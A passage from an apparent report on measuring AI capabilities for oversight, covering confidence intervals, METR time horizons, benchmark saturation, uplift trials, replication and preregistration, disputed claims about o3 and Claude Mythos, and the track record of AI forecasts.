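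Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations and counted how often the intervals contained the model's true ability, which they knew in advance. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They did worse with 30 or fewer questions, and were still unreliable for grouped questions even after Miller's correction.

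An error of 2.5 percentage points in coverage at 100 questions is tolerable. The usual formula fails more seriously when success rates are near 0% or 100%, as they often are in tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would imply that the model can never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. Under both, 0 successes out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%. Even 0 out of 100 is compatible with a rate of nearly 4%, which could be enough for an attacker who can try a thousand times.

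### How a scale can create a jump

The way a test counts success can still make a significant gain look much bigger or smaller than it is. As with the 32-step network attack described earlier, a small gain per step can greatly raise the chance of completing a whole task. The table shows this for a task with 20 independent steps, where the error rate per step halves with each row.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
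| --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97.5% | 60% |
| 98.75% | 78% |

Someone who followed only the last column would see a model go from nearly useless to fairly reliable within two or three releases, and might look for a breakthrough to explain it. The improvement per step was regular throughout. (Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide to them.)

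Researchers have argued about such jumps for years. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and much larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that more than 92% of the reported cases in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, used one of two scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

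Wei answered in a blog post that the harsh rule is the right one for many tasks, such as arithmetic, where people need every digit to be correct. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues gave a different reply in 2024, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. However, when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all the models the same practice for the test, as described earlier, the apparent emergence gradually faded.

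Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right that many of the famous jumps were products of the scoring, but Du's results suggest that some were not. Who is right matters less to an overseer, because the damage from a 20-step attack comes when somebody completes all 20 steps. A rise in completed attacks is therefore a real rise in danger, even if success per step improves smoothly. If a policy requires safeguards once a model completes half of such attacks, reaching that threshold takes about 96.6% success per step, and a model at 95% may be one release away. The share of steps completed is still useful as a warning, because it shows how close a model is getting while completed attacks are near zero.

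*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units. A degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody can say whether going from 40% to 50% on a benchmark is the same improvement as going from 85% to 95%. Scores can still put models in order, which is enough to tell whether a model has passed a particular score. But calling a result a step above the trend, or a steepening of it, assumes that the units are equal. The objection is therefore much more damaging to policy triggers based on the rate of progress than to those based on a fixed test result.

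### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is an attempt at more meaningful units. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses an estimate. Each model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

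chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, values close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model should succeed on half of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. It should succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 1 hour 11 minutes. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. Among tasks of roughly its own time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

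To calculate error bars, METR randomly resamples its data thousands of times, drawing first families of similar tasks, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. The resulting intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions, so an estimate of 12 hours might mean anything from 6 to 24. METR does this separately for each model instead of pairing models' results on the same tasks. Two models with overlapping intervals may therefore still differ clearly on the tasks they both attempted, and an overseer choosing between them should ask for that comparison.

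Those intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the choice of analysis. METR (2026) examined the reasonable alternative analyses in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* in March, after finding a mistake in its own method.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Correcting the mistake | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
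| Fitting other plausible curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | From 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min for Opus 4.6; little change for most models |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Allowing for noise in human times | Perhaps 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6 |

Most of these results fall inside the published intervals, but that is more because the intervals are wide than because the figure is well known. A rule that took effect at 10 hours would have applied to Opus 4.6 if it was measured on all the tasks, but not if it was measured on only the private ones. Nearly all the public tasks that made the difference came from one small set of AI research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the gap mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

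A model's time horizon can also fall when its results improve, because of how the curve is fitted. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy. Such failures make the whole curve flatter, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Because METR fits both ends of the curve together, a model's 80% horizon can fall when it gets better at the hardest tasks, as METR pointed out in January 2026.

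The time humans take to complete tasks is the least certain input. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's estimates within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how this uncertainty affects the results. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise horizons by 28–47%, whereas most of METR's corrections lower them. The growth rate is more reliable than any single model's horizon. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models alike leaves the ratios between their horizons nearly unchanged.

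Equal proportional gains in time horizon don't always reflect equal improvements in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A modest improvement in a model within that range would look like a large jump.

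### When models finish most of the test

Any test becomes less able to detect improvement once the best models pass nearly all of it, which researchers call saturation. If the old model misses only five of the 198 questions, a new model that answers everything correctly wins those five and loses none. Five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16, or about 6%, so even a perfect score would not be a statistically significant improvement at the 5% level.

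Saturation makes time-horizon estimates unreliable because the fitted curve has to extend past the longest task. In METR's March analysis, no task took more than 30 hours. Suppose one model has a true horizon of 60 hours and another has 120, both with a β of 0.6. On a 30-hour task, the first should succeed 60% of the time and the second 70%. METR had only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more after enlarging its collection in January 2026, so the two models' results would differ by just two or three tasks.

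That enlargement more than doubled the number of long tasks, from 14, and narrowed the error bars. But by February, METR was describing the larger collection as nearly saturated too, and in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20, it published a capability update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The method is least precise for the strongest models, for which an overseer would most want precise estimates.

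The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have plenty of room to improve on these tasks, but the tasks bring back the problem of inconsistent human judges.

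Another remedy is to replace pass or fail with a score that has no obvious ceiling. A continuous score contains more information per attempt, so testers need fewer attempts to tell two models apart. In July 2026, METR tried this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The results were still vulnerable to noise because the agents made changes, timed the training and kept their best result so far, which amounts to picking the best of many runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but when METR timed their final versions again, neither was faster than the starting point. The gains of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 shrank in the repeat but remained substantial.

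### Trials with people

Thresholds for biological weapons concern how much a model helps a person, which no automated test measures directly. Uplift trials measure this by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model. Anthropic has run such trials with experts and set its threshold at 2x, meaning people with the model score twice as well as people without it. One model reached 1.82x and a later one 1.97x. Anthropic then judged the next model to be slightly less helpful. It published no confidence intervals for these results.

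Without one, 1.97 can't be distinguished from 2. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each group had ten people and that individual scores typically differed from the average by 30%. The 95% interval around 1.97 would then run from about 1.5 to 2.6. The rise from 1.82 would be well within chance, and so would a small fall afterwards. To show that a true value of 1.97 was below 2, Anthropic would need around 3,000 people in each group. No company will run a trial of that size with experts, so a result so close to the line can't settle on which side the model falls. A company that reads 1.97x as a pass is making a judgement about risk, and it should defend the decision on those grounds. (Whether to apply safeguards without proof is a matter for the design of the trigger.)

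Hong and colleagues published a more rigorous trial in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The percentages amount to four successes in one group and five in the other, so few that the trial was unlikely to detect even a doubling. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models don't help, though headlines could easily present it that way. Hong and colleagues also pooled results from the individual tasks, where more people succeeded, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. Their 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced the novices'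 chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

The novice trial doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because the participants, tasks and models were different. Its advantage is that readers can see how uncertain the result is. Its main weakness for a decision in late 2026 is that the models it tested were more than a year old. A new trial takes months to organise and run.

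## Independent testing and the lessons of replication

Error bars can't correct for results a developer leaves out. Psychologists discovered how serious this problem can be when they repeated one another's published experiments. Their findings suggest how much an overseer should discount an announced result, and their remedies can be adapted to AI tests.

### What replication projects found

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports how 270 contributors repeated 100 studies published in three psychology journals in 2008. To limit cherry-picking, teams chose from a small pool of articles at a time and by default repeated the last experiment in the article they chose. They used the original materials where they could get them, asked the original researchers to comment on their plans, and registered the plans publicly before starting.

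Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. The replications were large enough that about 89 of those 97 should have succeeded if every effect was real and accurately measured, but only 35 did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. In other fields, *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016) reported success for 11 of 18 studies, and *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* reported a success rate of 28%.

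A failed replication doesn't prove that the original result was false, because the repeat may have differed in some way that nobody noticed. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues, 2018) repeated 21 experiments from the two journals with samples about five times as large as the originals. Thirteen succeeded, and effects averaged half the original size. According to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018), other researchers had bet on the outcomes beforehand, and the betting markets were right about 18 of the 21. This makes accidental differences a less plausible explanation for the failures, because the bettors could hardly have predicted their effects so well.

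One likely cause is publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a study of antidepressant trials in which 98% of the positive trials were published, but only 48% of the negative ones. If 50 of 100 trials were positive, a reader would find 49 positive and 24 negative, so the drugs would seem to work in two-thirds of trials instead of half.

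Publication bias also exaggerates effects that are real. In the earlier comparison of two models on 198 questions, the standard error was 2.2 points. If developers announce only statistically significant gains, a measured gain has to be at least 4.3 points to be announced. When the true gain is 2 points, about 15% of tests reach that threshold, and the gains they measure average 5.4 points. Someone who repeats the test should expect a gain of about 2 points. But when the true gain is 10 points, nearly every test is significant, and the average announced gain is about 10.

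An overseer should therefore expect barely significant gains to shrink a lot on a retest, and very large ones to hold up. In the psychology replications, 20 of the 32 original studies with the strongest evidence (p-values below 0.001) replicated, compared with 2 of the 11 with p-values above 0.04. Surprising findings also replicated less often, which is a problem for policy because they are the most likely to prompt action.

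The main remedy is preregistration. Researchers publish their hypothesis, method and planned analysis before they collect data, so they can't adjust them to suit the results. The strictest version is the registered report. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. They can still add other analyses afterwards if they label them as exploratory.

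*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Each paper's first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they are less sure of, so reduced bias may not explain the whole gap. *Preregistration in practice* made a broader comparison that included weaker forms of preregistration and found a smaller gap, with support rates of 64% in preregistered papers and 79% in the others. The typical effect was still less than half as large in the preregistered papers.

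### A protocol for capability claims

Suppose a policy requires safeguards once a model can complete half the tasks in a hacking test. An overseer who wanted a result as trustworthy as a registered report could require the following:

1. Before testing, the developer and the tester write down the exact model version, the tasks, the scoring rule and the score that counts as reaching the threshold.
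2. They fix the harness and the reasoning effort. If the concern is a well-funded attacker, the spending limit should be what such an attacker would spend.
3. They use enough tasks to settle the question. To tell a true success rate of 60% from the 50% line four times out of five takes about 200 unrelated tasks.
4. The tester keeps the tasks and solutions from the developer until the plan is public.
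5. Somebody outside the company runs the test, and neither their pay nor their future access depends on the score.
6. They report every run, including failures and abandoned attempts, and list any extra experiments separately.

The second step would have prevented a small confusion over GPT-6 Astra's launch. Fortune (2026) received a draft of the launch post with a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the published post had 99.9%. ARC Prize got the same two scores at maximum and at high reasoning effort. OpenAI told Fortune that it always verifies its results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. The choice of score made little difference here, but it could matter when a model is close to a threshold.

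The fourth step closes a loophole that journals seldom face. An AI test may take only hours, so a developer that has the tasks can run it privately and then "preregister" a test it knows the model will pass or, if passing would require expensive safeguards, one it knows the model will fail.

Capability claims are harder to replicate than psychology experiments in some ways. A psychologist can recruit new volunteers, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model. The developer may change the model between announcement and release, or withdraw it, and then nobody can repeat the original test. The developer also decides which evaluators get early access, so an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

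A failed replication also means something different in AI than in psychology. Many of the psychology effects may have been close to zero, whereas AI models keep improving. A claim that fails an outside test may be true of another model within months, so the announcement may be wrong mainly about the date. If the claim concerns a dangerous capability, a lower outside score may only mean that the outside testers spent less or elicited the ability badly. An overseer shouldn't cancel a trigger because of a lower score until somebody has explained the difference.

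### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, almost four months before releasing it. Candid.Technology quotes Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, as saying on a livestream that o3 could score over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power spent on each answer. The next-best model had scored 2%. FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI created and runs.

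OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own results, in which the model scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap between this score and OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, spent more computing power per problem, or tested a different set of problems. OpenAI's score may have come from an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

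Chance is a poor explanation for the 15-point gap, which is about four standard errors on samples of those sizes. The choice of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap either. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If the 290 included all of the original 180, and all 29 correct answers were among them, o3 would have scored only 16% on the original set. Some of the gap therefore probably came from differences in the harness, the computing power or the model itself.

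The model may well have changed. ARC Prize also found that the released o3 did significantly worse on its reasoning tests than the December preview, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* mentions changes in architecture and training data as possible causes. If so, Epoch AI tested a different model under the same name, so its test wasn't a replication of OpenAI's.

The 25% may still have been a fair description of what OpenAI could do in December with a large budget, though no outsider confirmed it. People who took it to describe the product released in April were misled. Even 10% was about five times the previous best score, so the improvement was large, but the announcement made it look more than twice as big.

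By then people already had another reason to distrust the result. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it hadn't known. OpenAI's funding became public on the day of the o3 announcement, and an Epoch AI contractor complained about the secrecy on the forum LessWrong. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, had apologized. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Gary Marcus called the way OpenAI had presented o3 "manipulative and disgraceful".

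Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any company's model on them and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. It asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received it only shortly before the o3 launch. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI admitted it should have done so more systematically. At the time of the clarification, it was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see.

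That holdout makes it possible to look for signs of an unfair advantage. If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions, they should do worse on problems whose solutions the company never had. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro:

| | Problems OpenAI can see in full | Held-out problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
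| Tier 4 (hardest) | 25% | 55% |

The difference in the first row is in the direction you'd expect if the model had an advantage, and the difference in the second is in the opposite direction, but neither is statistically significant. The test isn't very sensitive, because Epoch AI withholds solutions to only 53 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3. An advantage would have to be about 21 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The comparison is therefore evidence against wholesale memorisation in GPT-5.4 Pro, but we can learn little from it about a modest advantage, or about o3.

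Epoch AI reported a different fault in May 2026, when it warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, on June 12. Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Both the December claim and the April check had therefore relied on a flawed benchmark. Even an independent tester will reproduce scoring errors if they use the same wrong answer key.

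The corrected version has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4. Every model gets the same instructions and tools, and a run stops after a million tokens (the pieces of text that models process). QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that had defeated every AI, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Astra scored 97.6%, or about 40 of the 41 non-public problems. An overseer who dismissed progress in mathematics because of the o3 dispute would have been badly wrong within two years.

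### Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic limited access to a few large technology companies through Project Glasswing, a programme to fix flaws in important software before attackers could find them. Anthropic's voluntary policy did not require this restriction, because it no longer had a threshold for cyberattacks.

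Limiting access may have been prudent, but it kept most outsiders from checking the claim. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who thought the model seemed overhyped and wanted to know under what conditions it had found the flaws and how much people had helped. Others wanted governments to act at once, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat Mythos and the wider trend as a national security risk.

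The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was one of the few outsiders able to run its own tests. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up at a time when hacking ability was already improving rapidly. The biggest gains were on simulated attacks with many steps. In one simulation that no earlier model had completed, Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. (With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 60%.)

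However, as Quinn reported for the technology site Digit, the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. A Hacker News commenter quoted two reasons from the institute's paper: the simulated networks had no security staff fighting back, and a model lost no points for setting off alarms. The result supports the claim that Mythos could attack weakly defended networks by itself, which is already serious, but it can't show that a model meets a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns hardened real-world systems.

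In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and divided Anthropic's claim into two parts, since an attacker must first find a flaw and then exploit it. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

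Epoch AI used published scores, some of them from Anthropic, instead of running its own tests on Mythos. Four sets of tests accounted for much of the jump. Anthropic built one and the AI Security Institute built another, so the finding doesn't depend only on Anthropic's claims.

Epoch AI also explained why sensible people had disagreed. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos, found them about equally good at hacking, and concluded that the alarm was overblown. The version that Glasswing's members received in April was much stronger. Some of the benchmarks in those first comparisons were also nearly saturated. A protocol that named the exact version and used harder tasks would have avoided much of the argument.

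The evidence on discovering flaws was weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme. Companies that spend far more on searching will find more flaws even if the new model is no better at finding them than the old one.

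Reports from companies that used Mythos were mostly enthusiastic. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, though it also credited OpenAI's models. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, judged Mythos as good as elite human researchers but said the model had found no new kinds of flaw.

In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than earlier tools. This is a useful counterexample, but experts had already audited curl heavily and other AI scanners had searched it, so there may have been little left to find.

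A tester could settle the question by giving Mythos and an older model the same unexamined code and the same budget, then counting the confirmed flaws and false alarms from each, but nobody had published such a comparison. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was clearly a large advance in exploitation, but that its advantage in discovery probably came mainly from raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. Those advantages matter in practice because people have to check whatever the model reports.

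After critics accused his explainer video of alarmism, Wiblin asked *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and answered "50/50". That seems too sceptical about Mythos's ability to exploit vulnerabilities and about right for its ability to find them. In April, an overseer had enough evidence to justify faster patching and restricted access, but a rule that depended on Mythos defeating strong defences would have needed a test that the AI Security Institute hadn't run.

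### Claims that are cheap to check

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions already in the literature. Bloom had marked the problems as open because he didn't know about those papers. Finding them was useful, but it wasn't the achievement the executive had announced, and anyone could confirm this by reading the papers.

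By autumn 2026, AI companies were publishing many of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions that OpenAI released more than 700 proofs in October. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is true as stated, and nobody has to trust the company, the model or a human referee. Checking proofs by hand takes far more work. In the second round of First Proof, a competition that used recently solved but unpublished problems, the organisers needed thirty experts to grade 39 submissions.

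A proof checker can verify a proof of the wrong statement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier project that ran an AI system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine came from seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously solved. Of the other three, one depended on what Erdős had meant by "density", and the AI had settled only a part or a variant of the other two. An expert therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original question, though this is much less work than checking the proof.

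Lean also can't show how a company obtained a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom draw on a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that companies announce successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, and don't make clear how much mathematicians helped. It can also be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature. If one company solves 20 of the 25 problems it tries and another solves 20 of 1,000, their announcements could be identical, although the first system succeeds 80% of the time and the second 2%.

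Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to supply the missing information. Bloom chose 68 difficult conjectures that were open in August 2026, and each model gets one attempt at each, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The results include the conjectures a model failed to solve. Of the first five models tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%) and the others solved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean.

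By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in OpenAI's October release. The two results are compatible because OpenAI may have used a stronger model, spent far more than $300 per problem, made many attempts or had mathematicians guide the work. Epoch AI keeps solutions like these, and its own less systematic attempts, separate from the official scores.

One valid proof is enough if a policy threshold depends only on whether AI can do something at all. If the threshold depends on what an ordinary user could achieve, or on how fast AI research is speeding up, an overseer also needs to know the success rate and the cost. The overseer could ask the company for the list of problems it attempted, its total spending and a record of any human help, all of which the company could provide without releasing the model.

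A working exploit is often nearly as easy to check as a proof, because a tester can run it on an isolated copy of the software. But publishing it before the software's maker has fixed the flaw would help attackers. To check such claims safely, a small group of testers has to examine the evidence in private, and the public has to trust their account.

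## Using forecasts to judge whether a result is a surprise

An outside test can confirm a high score, but it can't show whether the score should have been expected. If a model crosses a capability threshold around the date forecasters predicted a year earlier, an overseer's existing plans should already cover it. If it crosses a year before that date, the plans for the next threshold are probably too slow as well. Telling these cases apart requires a forecast written down before the release, because people who know a result tend to remember having expected it.

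Metaculus, a forecasting website, lets anyone enter a probability and combines the entries. Prediction markets let people bet money, and the price serves as the forecast. Research groups also survey AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events.

### Measuring accuracy and surprise

The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened:

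Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. For example, someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying 30% and 0.25 by saying 10%.

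*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) names two components of the Brier score, calibration and resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They have good resolution if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

For a single result, surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that forecasters gave it:

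surprise = −log₂(p)

The surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p, measured in bits. An event with a 50% chance, such as a coin landing heads, carries one bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds another. An event with a 1% chance carries 6.6 bits. For a benchmark score, p can be the forecast chance of a result at least that high.

Suppose forecasters put a benchmark's year-end score at a median of 40, with a 90% interval from 30 to 55, and the result is 60. If the forecast is right, there is a 5% chance of a result above 55. Assuming that the upper half of the forecast follows a normal curve, 55 is 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so

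standard deviation = (55 − 40) / 1.645 ≈ 9.1

The result is 20 points above the median, or about 2.2 standard deviations. The chance of that is 1.4%, which corresponds to 6.1 bits of surprise.

Now suppose that only 60% of these forecasters' past 90% intervals contained the truth. If the misses fell equally on both sides, the chance of a result above 55 is really 20%, and 55 is only 0.84 standard deviations above the median:

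standard deviation = (55 − 40) / 0.84 ≈ 17.8

The result is then 1.1 standard deviations above the median. A result at least that high had a 13% chance, so the surprise falls to 2.9 bits. An overseer who follows a dozen unrelated benchmarks should expect one or two surprises of this size every year, even if the pace of progress doesn't change.

The correction is uncertain. If the 60% came from 12 hits on 20 past questions, the forecasters' true hit rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which puts the chance of a score of 60 or more between 25% and 5%. The forecasters are almost certainly overconfident, but 20 questions aren't enough to show by how much.

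### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity in a large tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the first 38 questions to resolve. Four of these questions were about AI. Three concerned benchmarks of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY), and the fourth concerned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, with the surprise in bits.

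| | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 9.3% (3.4) | 21.4% (2.2) |
| MMLU | 7.2% (3.8) | 25% (2.0) |
| QuALITY | 20.1% (2.3) | 43.5% (1.2) |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% (5.4) | 8.6% (3.5) |

These are large misses, but they don't show that AI jumped in July 2025. By December 2024, 15 people had answered Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* Their median was November 2025, with a 25% chance by June. This implies a chance of between 25% and 50% by July, or one to two bits of surprise, even though their question was stricter because it required a publicly available model. Most of the badly surprised forecasters had made their predictions in 2022. Progress over the three years was much faster than they had expected, but much of the evidence for this had appeared before the medal.

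An overseer should keep forecasts from several dates. A two-year-old forecast is useful for judging whether long-term plans assumed the right pace of progress, but one from the month before a release is better for judging whether the release is a surprise.

### The record since 2025

The AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked 421 people to forecast 2025's benchmark results. Its readers expected fast progress, and half of those surveyed thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their forecasts with the results:

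| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a good record for a year in which the FrontierMath score rose twentyfold. The forecasters' 80% intervals were also about the right width, containing the result 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and 70% for Cybench. The forecasters did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to High, which it did.

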